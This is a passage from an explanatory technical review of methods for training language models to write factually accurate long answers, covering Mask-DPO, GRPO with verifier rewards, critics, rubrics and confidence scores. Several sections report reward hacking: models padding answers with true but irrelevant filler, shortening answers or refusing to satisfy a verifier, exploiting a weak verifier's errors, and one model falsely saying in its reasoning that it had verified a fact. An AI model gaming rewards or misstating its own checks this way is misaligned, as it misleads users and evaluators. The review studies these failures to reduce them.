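Mask-DPO keeps the pairs but leaves some sentences out of the loss. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so the two terms in the DPO loss can be restricted to

- the true sentences in the preferred answer, and
- the false sentences in the rejected answer.

The model still reads the omitted sentences as context, but training neither rewards nor penalises them. In the Solvander example, the wrong date for her doctorate would no longer gain probability, but neither would her home town and university, which are in the same sentence. In the rejected answer, her correct date of death would lose probability along with the prize and Toronto. Sentences that mix correct and incorrect claims are common, so sentence labels remain a coarse signal.

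Gu and colleagues labelled their training data with ANAH-v2, a model that checks sentences, and also used it as the main judge of the results. They graded the answers with FActScore too, as a useful second check.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Accurate sentences (ANAH-v2) | Supported claims (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

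Both judges rank the methods in the same order, but masking beats ordinary DPO by 9 points when scored by the model that labelled the training data, and by only 2 when scored with FActScore.

On biographies, which were absent from the training data, Mask-DPO raised precision from 30.3% to 39.4%. Supported claims per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2, and unsupported ones from 31.6 to 15.2. Gu and colleagues also ran Tian and colleagues' recipe on the same model, which gave 38.0% precision with 15.9 supported and 24.0 unsupported claims. Putting these average claim counts into the formula for F1 at 20 gives about 0.49 for the model before this training, 0.51 for Mask-DPO and 0.53 for Tian and colleagues' recipe. Mask-DPO is therefore better for a reader who wants few errors, but not clearly better for one who also wants detail.

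Covering more topics helped more than asking more questions per topic. Training on one question for each of 2,682 topics gave an ANAH-v2 score of 69.0%, while three questions for each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. Gu and colleagues suggest that training on one topic also adjusts the model's knowledge of related topics. A simpler explanation is that the model learns to leave out doubtful details in general, which would fit the drop in supported claims on biographies.

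### Pairs that teach brevity or style

An answer often becomes more accurate when it loses its false claims, and it also becomes shorter. If most preferred answers are shorter than the rejected ones, a model can reduce the DPO loss by writing less, whether or not it learns which claims are doubtful. Chen and colleagues therefore accept a pair only if

- the better answer's precision is more than 0.1 higher, and
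- its length is within 10% of the worse answer's.

They sampled ten answers per prompt, chose the pair with the largest precision gap among those that met both conditions, and dropped the prompt if no pair did. About 4,000 prompts yielded 3,700 pairs. The full and trimmed versions of the Solvander paragraph differ in precision by 0.175, but they would not qualify as a pair because removing the claims about the prize and Toronto shortens the text by 23%, from 61 words to 47. A suitable partner for the full paragraph would need true claims in place of the false ones, such as the name of Solvander's doctoral supervisor.

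Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model under this rule as a baseline for online training. It made slightly more supported claims than the original model, but a judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. Answers matched for length can still differ in content, because one can replace specific facts with vague or irrelevant ones.

Without the rule, training doesn't always make answers shorter. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 made more claims per biography after training with the Wikipedia scorer. Lin and colleagues found that factual pairs shortened biographies by about 5%, while helpfulness pairs lengthened them by 22%, so mixing the two partly offsets the bias.

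Paired answers can differ accidentally in style as well as length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) examined machine-made pairs for teaching Llama 3 8B the content of 265 articles. The rejected answer was factually wrong in only about a third of the pairs. The rest differed only in style, as did 85% of the pairs in another dataset. The task was to add new knowledge, not to improve long answers, but the same problem can occur in any recipe that accepts pairs with nearly equal scores.

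*EAVer* (2026) takes the opposite approach in training a verifier. The two outputs in each of its 794 pairs share the same claims, searches and evidence and differ only in their verdicts. A mask limits the preference loss to the verdict tokens, so the model can't lower the loss by changing its style. Such pairs are easy to make for a list of verdicts but harder to make for a biography. Someone would have to edit single facts while keeping the text natural, and a correction taken from a reference work could introduce facts that the model doesn't know.

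Pairs based on general preferences can favour the less accurate answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) corrects these cases by labelling each answer as factual or not. Labelling whole answers takes less work than checking every sentence, but it can't show which parts of an answer are wrong.

Even labels for single words don't settle how much a model should write. *BALTO* (2026), which presents a token-level reinforcement learning method, warns that penalties alone may encourage short answers, while a fixed reward for every accurate token may encourage padding. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead subtracts a small fixed amount, ε, from the reward for each claim. A correct claim scores 1 − ε and a wrong one scores −ε, so a claim with probability p of being correct adds p − ε on average. If ε were 0.3, including any claim with more than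 a 30% chance of being right would raise the average reward. That is a very lenient standard for a biography, and the reward still doesn't depend on whether the claim is useful.

### When the pairs go out of date

Stored pairs contain answers the model wrote before training. Suppose a few hundred updates teach it to stop giving Solvander a post in Toronto, but it now invents a second textbook more often. The old pairs still penalise the Toronto claim, but none includes the second textbook because the model hadn't yet written about it when the developer collected the samples.

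*FactAlign* addresses this by training in three rounds, each with new prompts and new answers from the latest version of the model. F1 at 100 was 77.1% after one round and 86.5% after three. The later rounds also added training data, so fresh answers may not account for the whole gain. Training repeatedly on the original answers made the results worse, which suggests that extra training time was not the cause of the gain. *Style-Debiased DPO* reports a related problem on its own task, where accuracy dropped sharply late in training with every preference loss tested.

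More frequent rounds would keep the data closer to the model's current answers, but each round requires another full set of verifier scores. Scoring fresh answers at every update would bring back the speed problem that stored pairs avoid.

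## What happens when a verifier's score becomes the reward in live training?

Online training avoids the problem of outdated pairs, because the verifier scores answers that the model has just written. But training reinforces anything that raises the score, and a model can raise a factuality score in ways that make its answers worse.

### Group relative policy optimization

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that compares each answer's reward with its group's average. If N answers to one prompt earn the rewards R_1 to R_N, the advantage of answer i is

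A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_N) / N

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and developers usually add a KL penalty. Because all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, its true and false claims become more or less likely together, as with DPO on whole answers.

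The three Solvander biographies form a group, and the reward for each is S/(T + 1), where S is its number of supported claims and T is its total number of claims.

| Version | S | T | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paragraph | 7 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Without the prize and Toronto | 7 | 8 | 0.78 | +0.14 |
| First sentence only | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.14 |

Plain precision favoured single-sentence answers. Adding 1 to the denominator reverses that, because an answer whose claims are all correct scores 0.50 with one claim and 0.91 with ten.

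### Meta's three-part reward

Chen and colleagues, at Meta, built their reward around this fraction:

R = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

The log term rewards detail. J is meant to keep answers relevant and useful. The untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes its own answer and compares it with the one being scored. J is 1 if it prefers the answer being scored, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

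The Meta researchers wanted a model that reasons before it answers, but existing reasoning models did badly on facts. On six sets of long-form questions, DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for the related DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. The researchers suspected that reinforcement learning on maths and code had not addressed factual accuracy.

Llama 4 wrote 7,000 fact-seeking questions in the style of real chatbot requests. For 3,000 of these, the model being trained wrote ten answers to each question and then learned to imitate the most precise one. GRPO training used the other 4,000 questions, with four answers to each. VeriScore checked only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Even the fast parallel version of the verifier used 32 of the 72 GPUs in the online run.

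The table gives averages over the six question sets, which include Min and colleagues' 183 biographies, 250 questions about specific objects and concepts, and two sets chosen for their difficulty. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer over the untrained model's.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
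| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. It made 23% more supported claims than the untrained model and about half as many unsupported ones (10.8 per answer, down from 22.1), and GPT-4o rated its answers slightly better.

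DPO reached almost the same precision as the online model, so the online model's clearest advantage is its win rate, 54.4% against 37.8% for DPO. Online training explains only part of that gap, because the DPO pairs ranked answers by precision alone, while the main GRPO reward also included relevance. GRPO with the precision reward alone is the fairer comparison, and its win rate was 43.5%, so the relevance bonus accounts for about two-thirds of the gap.

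Training changed the model's answer to a sample question about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The untrained model invented a founder, a deadly riot in 1839 and a career at the hospital for the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The trained model left out such details. Its answer gave the hospital's address and founding date twice each, and added that the hospital, like many others, played a critical role during COVID-19. In its reasoning, the trained model wrote that the address should be correct "as I've verified it before", though it could not look anything up.

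Chen and colleagues checked claims and judged relevance with different models in training than in testing, which makes it less likely that the trained model had merely learned one judge's quirks. However, training and testing both followed the VeriScore procedure, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

### True facts about the wrong thing

In an early experiment at Meta, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law, so the answer was precise and detailed but contained almost no information about Wildes.

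Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the score rises in a way that defeats its purpose. The Solvander paragraph shows how much the main Meta reward can rise this way. With seven supported claims out of ten, the paragraph scores 7/11 = 0.64, or 0.74 with the relevance bonus. If the model adds 20 true filler claims about limestone aquifers, the score is 27/31 = 0.87 even without the bonus. Five filler claims are enough to offset the lost bonus. An answer in the Wildes style, with one fact about Solvander and 20 about aquifers, would score 21/22 = 0.95.

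The fraction can also be written in terms of U, the number of unsupported claims:

S/(T + 1) = 1 − (U + 1)/(T + 1)

Filler raises T without changing U, so it can add at most (U + 1)/(T + 1) to the score. For the Solvander paragraph that is 0.36, well above the relevance bonus of 0.1. For an answer with 30 claims and one error it is only 0.06, so padding that loses the bonus always lowers the total reward. The bonus is therefore large enough to deter padding on subjects where the model can state many facts correctly, but too small on subjects where it can state only a few.

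The results only partly fit this. On one of the two hard question sets, training raised precision from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. The trained model's win rate there was 47.1%, the lowest of the six, which would be expected if many of the new claims were filler. But the untrained model's precision was nearly as low on biographies, at 25.9%, and the trained model won 59.8% of comparisons there.

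The ablations, which add or remove one part of the reward at a time, give stronger evidence of padding. Adding a small detail reward without the relevance bonus raised precision from 69.7% to 74.5% but cut the win rate to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Such statements are easy to get right, which would explain the higher precision. Increasing the detail reward tenfold with the relevance bonus in place brought the problem back in a milder form.

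Amatya and colleagues repeated the training at a tenth of the original scale, and they too found that the reward rose with the number of filler claims. They point out that setting λ to 0 doesn't remove the incentive to write more, because S/(T + 1) is higher for the longer of two equally precise answers.

#### Weighting claims and setting minimum lengths

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a medical model, reports the same problem with a penalty based on the share of false claims. A model can cheat the penalty by diluting its errors with true statements of little value, or by shortening its answers until there is little left to penalise.

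The Baichuan developers counter dilution by grouping claims that mean nearly the same thing and counting each group once. They then weight each remaining claim by its similarity to the closest-matching sentence in the answer. This stops a model from earning credit by repeating a fact in new words. It probably does less about the Wildes problem, because a claim about immigration law closely matches the sentence it came from, even when that sentence strays from the question.

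Against brevity, they make the factual penalty depend on how good the answer is otherwise:

R = R_task + g(R_task) × R_fact

R_task is the score for medical quality, and R_fact is minus the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain. The factor g is almost 0 when R_task is below 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85, and almost 1 above 0.95. Errors therefore barely reduce the reward until the model's answers score well on medical quality.

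In *Baichuan-M3*, the share of claims that were refuted fell from 4.68% to 2.45% with this reward, while the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell from 66.2 to 65.1. The comparison doesn't include the number of claims per answer, so some of the improvement could come from answers making more claims overall rather than fewer refuted ones.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) uses a simpler guard against brevity. Half of its reward falls as errors accumulate. The other half is all or nothing, and the model gets it only if it states at least as many facts as the untrained model did. If the untrained model wrote the ten-claim Solvander paragraph, a model that dropped the false claims about the prize and Toronto would have eight claims left and lose 0.5, more than it could gain by making fewer errors.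 It would have to replace the false claims instead. That is reasonable in finance, where the model has documents to take facts from, but a model writing from memory might only be able to replace them with other guesses.

### One point for an answer with no contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) dropped claim counts from the reward. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) gives an answer 1 point if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Adding filler therefore can't make up for an error. A biography with a wrong date scores 0 whether it has 10 claims or 30, and each extra claim is another chance for a contradiction.

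Training with this system also ran two to four times as fast as with a VeriScore reward. Before training, the researchers searched the web once for each prompt and stored up to ten pages. During training, a keyword search picks eight passages from those pages, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, compares them with the whole answer in a single pass, without splitting the answer into claims.

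They trained two smaller Qwen3 models with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model. The long-answer column gives the average share of incorrect claims in biographies and in answers to questions about mostly little-known people, places and things. The short-answer column covers two sets of factual questions on which the model could say "I don't know". For general requests, AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies.

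| Training of Qwen3-8B | Incorrect claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Imitation of its most accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, overall quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Training with Binary RAR and training with VeriScore cut errors in long answers by similar amounts, but the VeriScore-trained model became much less helpful on general requests. Tong Chen and colleagues found that it tended to write vague, obviously true statements. They mention no relevance bonus for this baseline, so it resembles the Meta runs that lacked a relevance bonus, which also had low win rates. The table therefore doesn't show that Binary RAR beats Meta's full reward.

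As the row for the quality judge shows, rewarding only what a judge liked made long answers less accurate than before. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by just 0.1 on a ten-point scale. A much larger relevance bonus would therefore be a risky way to fix Meta's padding problem.

The researchers also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability, and then reported results on those same tests. Some of the preserved helpfulness may therefore come from when they stopped training.

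#### Why refusing earns the reward

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1 point, the same as a correct answer. A model trained only to maximize the reward could refuse every question. The KL penalty makes the model refuse selectively.

If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the starting model and r(y) is its reward. Since r is either 0 or 1, every passing answer gets the same boost, and passing answers keep their probabilities relative to one another. The ideal result is close to the starting model with its failing answers removed.

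Suppose the starting model nearly always gives the right birth year for a famous chemist and almost never says "I don't know". The verifier passes both replies, so the model should keep giving the year. If nearly all the dates it gives for Solvander's doctorate are wrong, removing them leaves mostly refusals. This doesn't require anyone to label which questions the model can answer.

The trained model behaved much like this. On PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying fame, it declined 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. By those figures, its correct answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%. When the researchers forbade refusals, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

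#### Why long answers suffer

A long answer has to get everything past the verifier. If each claim has a 95% chance of causing no contradiction, and the claims are independent, an answer passes with probability 0.95 to the power of its number of claims:

- 5 claims: 77%
- 10 claims: 60%
- 30 claims: 21%

A model can pass more often by writing less, even if it can't identify which of its claims are wrong and remove only those. In a test with β at 0.001, the model did this and produced very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented it. The main experiments used 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the 4-billion-parameter model, so a developer probably has to find a safe value for each model.

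In the main run, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. This is good evidence that the model could to some extent distinguish doubtful claims from the rest, since cutting claims at random would have removed more than half of the correct ones too. These averages give an F1 at 20 of 0.35 before training and 0.51 after.

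An answer with one error scores 0, the same as an answer with ten. If each claim about an obscure person has only an 80% chance of passing, a 30-claim biography passes about once in 800 attempts. Unless one of the eight sampled answers is very short or a refusal, all eight will usually score 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When exactly one answer passes, it has a large influence, because the version of GRPO used here divides advantages by the spread of the group's scores. The passing answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each failing one gets about −0.4. For obscure subjects, the passing answer will often be the shortest.

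#### What slips through

Under its instructions, the verifier awards the point when an answer contains information that the documents neither support nor contradict. If the model corrected the date of Solvander's doctorate to 1941, the paragraph would probably earn full marks with the Toronto post still in it. The false prize might also pass, unless the verifier treated a complete list of her awards as evidence against it. This gap could be large, since the search results in Song and colleagues' sample left many claims undecided and contradicted very few.

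The researchers found the ten stored pages by searching with an existing chatbot answer to the same prompt, so the pages are likely to cover what a typical answer says. They may be less likely to contradict an unusual invented claim.

Still, the model doesn't seem to have relied on this loophole much. The tests used a stricter rule that required retrieved text to support each claim, and errors fell sharply under that rule too. Perhaps the easiest way to avoid contradictions is to leave out all doubtful details, since the model can't predict which ones the documents will cover.

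The advantage of the lenient rule is that the model learns nothing false when the retrieved pages are unrelated to the subject, because every answer in the group gets the same score. A rule that required support would penalize true but poorly documented claims.

Tong Chen and colleagues tested the binary score and the focus on contradictions separately, and neither was enough alone. Converting VeriScore to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5 still made the model less helpful. Rewarding the percentage of claims without a contradiction led to true but less relevant statements, as had happened at Meta. When the same verifier gave a score from 0 to 10 instead of 0 or 1, the model learned to write in a style that the verifier scored more highly.

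### A critic that looks for the likeliest error

Binary RAR uses a verifier to look for any error in a whole answer, which is hard when the answer is long. Checking every claim is more thorough but takes more work as answers grow. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second language model, called a critic, that reads the answer and picks out one claim it predicts is wrong. An outside verifier then checks only that claim.

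In the Solvander example, the critic might challenge the claim about the Toronto post. If the verifier rejects the claim, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0, and if it accepts the claim, the rewards are reversed. Both models train on these rewards. Once the writer stops mentioning Toronto, the critic has to challenge another claim, such as the date of the doctorate.

An answer is free of errors if its worst claim is correct, so checking only the claim a perfect critic picks would give the same reward as checking every claim. A real critic sometimes picks a true claim from an answer that also contains a false one, and the faulty answer passes.

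Wu and colleagues used fresh answers in every round but updated the models with DPO instead of GRPO. They trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others, with FActScore as the verifier. They told the model to write exactly four or eight sentences, which limits how much it can gain by writing less. The table shows results for the eight-sentence biographies from Qwen3-4B. The second row is Tian and colleagues' recipe, which checks every claim.

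| Training of Qwen3-4B | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Every claim checked | 20.7 | 6.0 | 77.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Critic without training | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Random verdicts from the verifier | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

The trained critic used 48,000 checks, while the full method used about 342,000. With Qwen3-8B, the critic reached 88.9% precision with 77,000 checks, and the full method reached 86.7% with 439,000. The lead in precision is small for a test on 50 people, and the same verifier supplied both the training signal and the final score. The saving in checks is much larger, but the count leaves out the computation needed to train and run a second model.

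Part of the benefit may come from the critic identifying a single claim instead of averaging over many. When claims overlap, averaging counts the same fact several times.

The untrained critic looks slightly better on precision, but the model trained against it made fewer correct claims than it had at the start. The model had learned to avoid the kinds of claim this critic flagged. By the end, about 81% of the claims the untrained critic flagged were correct, so it was no longer finding many errors. The figure for the trained critic was about 60%.

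In the first rounds with Qwen3-8B, while the critic was being trained, the critic often flagged trivial or correct claims, and the writer's precision fell from 65.3% to 64.1% before it began to rise.

### Rewarding an answer for what it covers

None of these rewards specifies what an answer should contain. Meta's detail term rewards any true claim, and Binary RAR gives no reward for content. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each training question a rubric, a checklist of the information a good answer should include. Two commercial models each drafted a checklist, and a third model merged them and marked each point as required or optional.

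If an answer covers only some of the required points, its coverage score is

C = 0.8 × (required points covered / required points in total)

Once an answer covers all the required points, optional points can raise its score from 0.8 to 1. Suppose the rubric for Solvander requires her profession, her groundwater maps, her textbook, her years as head of the hydrological office and her dismissal in 1958. The example biography covers four of the five, omitting the dismissal, so C = 0.64. Adding twenty facts about aquifers would not change C, but mentioning the dismissal would raise it to 0.8. Of the rewards described here, only this one would penalize that omission.

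Wang and colleagues combined coverage with two other terms in their preferred reward:

R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1J

G is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer has support and 0 otherwise, and J is again a judge's preference for the answer over the untrained model's. If the judge prefers both the running biography and a version without its three false claims, the original scores 0 + 0.26 + 0.1 = 0.36 and the corrected version scores 0.86. The first sentence alone, without the judge's approval, would score 0.56. The corrected biography therefore scores highest, but the first sentence alone still scores higher than the full biography with its errors.

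They trained two small reasoning models with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document to work from. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. "Fully supported" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences. The last two columns show a different kind of test: CL-bench, whose tasks have their own checklists, and creative writing, where a judge compares each text with one from a fixed model.

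| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Fully supported | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Support and rubric | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
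| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the questions asked for, and the model got worse at unrelated tasks. Coverage fell more sharply, from 36.4% to 16.3%, in the other model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In early runs, the Llama's answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

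The rubric alone had the opposite effect. Answers more than doubled in length, and fewer than one in ten was fully supported. A rubric lists what a good answer contains, whether or not the model being trained can recall it, so it rewards the model for attempting points it doesn't know. Human-written training answers cause the same problem.

For both models, only the preferred combination beat the untrained version on support and on both unrelated tests. Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers rose modestly, from 21.4% to 27.3%. The row with support, detail and relevance uses an adaptation of Meta's reward that replaces precision with the all-or-nothing G, so it provides little evidence of how the original would have done.

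The averages also obscure weak results when the models write from memory. When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies without a document, the share of fully supported answers fell from about 10% before training to under 1% after training with any of the five rewards. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to missing knowledge about the people, which this training doesn't supply. The Llama model did best with the adapted Meta reward. One judge found 16% of its biographies fully supported and the other found 41%, but the biographies contained only about three to five factual sentences each. The preferred reward's gains in support therefore come largely from tasks that provide a document.

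### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier's mistakes mostly add noise in ordinary testing, but in online training the model can learn to exploit them. An answer that benefits from a mistake gets a higher reward, so the model writes more answers like it. The random verdicts in Wu and colleagues' experiment did less harm because they contained no pattern to exploit, and precision ended slightly below where it started.

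*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the more dangerous kind of error in medical and scientific answers. It trained models against either a weaker verifier, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had a separate panel of stronger graders score the same answers. With the weaker verifier, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off, peaking at 0.293 at step 200. With the stronger verifier, the panel's score reached 0.316 and was still rising when training ended.

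The experiments also tracked the rubric points that answers newly won from the verifier during training. With the weaker verifier, the share of these that the panel rejected rose by 26 percentage points in medicine and 12 in science from the first checkpoint to the last. With the stronger verifier, the share didn't grow, but it stayed between 15% and 28%. A developer who watched only the training reward would see both runs improving, so it is worth having a second verifier grade a sample of answers throughout training and stopping the run when the second verifier's scores level off.

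## Can a model learn to leave out or soften single claims?

If a model refuses to write about Henrike Solvander, it avoids three bad claims but loses seven good ones. A reward for the whole answer can teach it to drop doubtful claims, as the binary reward did, but that reward doesn't show which claim was wrong. Other methods make the decision claim by claim. Instead of stating a doubtful claim outright, the model can do one of three things:

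- omit it
- express doubt ("I am not sure when she took her doctorate")
- say something less specific ("she took her doctorate around 1940")

The best choice depends on the error. Solvander took her doctorate in 1941, so "around 1940" fixes the wrong date, although "in the 1930s" would still be false. Making the Toronto claim vaguer doesn't help, because no source mentions any post abroad. Expressing doubt also works poorly, because "I am not sure when she taught in Toronto" still implies that she taught there. Leaving out an invented event is safer, but the reader gets no sign that anything is missing.

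### Writing doubt into the training answers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, taught models to express doubt about single facts. They had GPT-4o check each claim in the model's own answers with the FActScore procedure, then rewrite each answer in two ways. The good version keeps the supported claims and turns unsupported ones into statements of doubt. The bad version expresses doubt about the supported claims and states the unsupported ones as fact. For example, it might say "I am not sure where Solvander came from" and then give 1938 as the year of her doctorate.

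They also capped the share of doubtful statements to keep the text readable. With a cap of 20%, Solvander's seven supported claims allow one or two statements of doubt, and any other unsupported claims are left out.

In training, the model first imitated the good versions. DPO then trained it to prefer the good version to the original answer, and the original to the bad version. The table shows average counts per biography. Precision excludes statements of doubt.

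| Training of Mistral 7B | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Statements of doubt | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 27.9 | – | 38.8% |
| Imitation | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 54.5% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 65.4% |

Asking the untrained model to express doubt raised precision only to 43.6%. Training removed about 21 incorrect claims and 5 correct ones per biography, but added only 6 statements of doubt. The model therefore learned mostly to omit claims, although the method was designed to teach it to express doubt.

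*LoGU* tested whether the doubts were in the right places by turning each one into a short question and counting the doubt as accurate if the model got the question wrong. By this test, 80.7% of the doubts were accurate in biographies and 54.6% in answers to LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. The LongFact result is more impressive because the untrained model got only about 14% of its claims wrong there, compared with about 61% in biographies, and doubts placed at random would have been accurate at roughly those rates.

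### Doubt in short and long answers

Open-ended questions make it hard to compare how well models express doubt, because each model chooses different details to mention. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, fixes the details in advance. A long question might ask for an introduction to *The Godfather* that covers its director, cast and release date. Each detail also has its own short question with a stored answer. The benchmark has about 4,000 long questions and more than 20,000 short ones, on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. A fact counts as unknown to a model if the model gets the short question wrong in all five attempts.

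The researchers told ten models from 2023 and 2024 to express doubt about anything they were unsure of. In long answers, no model expressed doubt about more than 6% of the facts it didn't know. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on short answers, on long answers prepared as in *LoGU*, or on a mixture of both.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Unknown facts doubted, long answers | Unknown facts doubted, short answers | Known facts stated correctly, long answers | Known facts stated correctly, short answers |
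|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 2.4% | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| Short answers | 13.4% | 38.6% | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| Mixture | 34.2% | 38.1% | 65.7% | 79.4% |
| Long answers | 40.7% | 71.3% | 57.6% | 61.0% |

Training on short answers had only a small effect on long ones, while training on long answers changed both. Training only on short questions to save money is therefore likely to do little for long answers.

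Long-answer training also lowered the share of known facts that the model stated in long answers, by 24 points. We can count a known fact as handled well when the model states it correctly, and an unknown one when the model expresses doubt. By this measure, the share handled well barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%. The training is therefore worthwhile only if a false statement does more harm than a missing true one. The mixture did slightly better, with 53.6% handled well.

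### A confidence score for every claim

In *LoGU*, the model either marks a claim as uncertain or doesn't. CURE, the method in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trains a model to give each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. The model first reasons about the question, then lists its claims with their scores. A filter removes claims that score below a chosen threshold, and the model writes up the rest with the scores shown. If Solvander's profession scored 0.95, the 1938 doctorate 0.4 and the Toronto post 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 would keep only her profession.

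The developers trained Llama 3.1 8B in three stages:

1. **Format.** The model wrote answers in the new format and VeriScore checked the claims. A larger Llama model then corrected the scores, to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. The model imitated the corrected answers. A round of GRPO then rewarded claims that were relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
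2. **Confidence.** The model trained with DPO on pairs that contained the same claims. The preferred answer had corrected scores and matching reasoning, so the pairs taught the model about confidence and little else.
3. **Accuracy.** GRPO rewarded each correct claim with 0.4 points and deducted 0.6 for each wrong one. The updates skipped the words and numbers that express confidence, so this stage couldn't directly push the scores up.

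The developers also tried rewarding accuracy and good confidence scores together, but about 95% of the scores then ended up above 0.9. They give two reasons. As the model makes fewer errors, giving every claim a high score becomes a good strategy. GRPO also compares whole answers, which differ much more in their claims than in how well the scores fit those claims.

CURE raised precision from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. The same base model trained with Meta's three-part reward reached 79.4% and 47.1%. The comparison may favour CURE somewhat, because VeriScore checked CURE's own list of claims but extracted the claims from the Meta model's text.

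CURE's confidence scores are less impressive, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.68 on all three test sets. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Solvander's seven correct claims and three wrong ones make 21 pairs, and at that rate about 14 would be in the right order. A threshold high enough to remove all three wrong claims would probably remove some correct ones too.

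On biographies, the untrained model's token probabilities ranked claims slightly better (AUROC 0.691) than CURE's scores (0.676). *Think Through Uncertainty* suggests the untrained model looks well calibrated there because its confidence and accuracy are both low. That might explain a good average match between confidence and accuracy, but not the higher AUROC, which depends only on how the claims rank.

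### Marking the reasoning before writing the answer

A reasoning model can consider a doubtful fact without putting it in the answer. *Only Say What You Know* uses this in a method called calibration-aware generation. The model reasons as usual but marks each step as reliable or unreliable, then bases its answer on the reliable steps.

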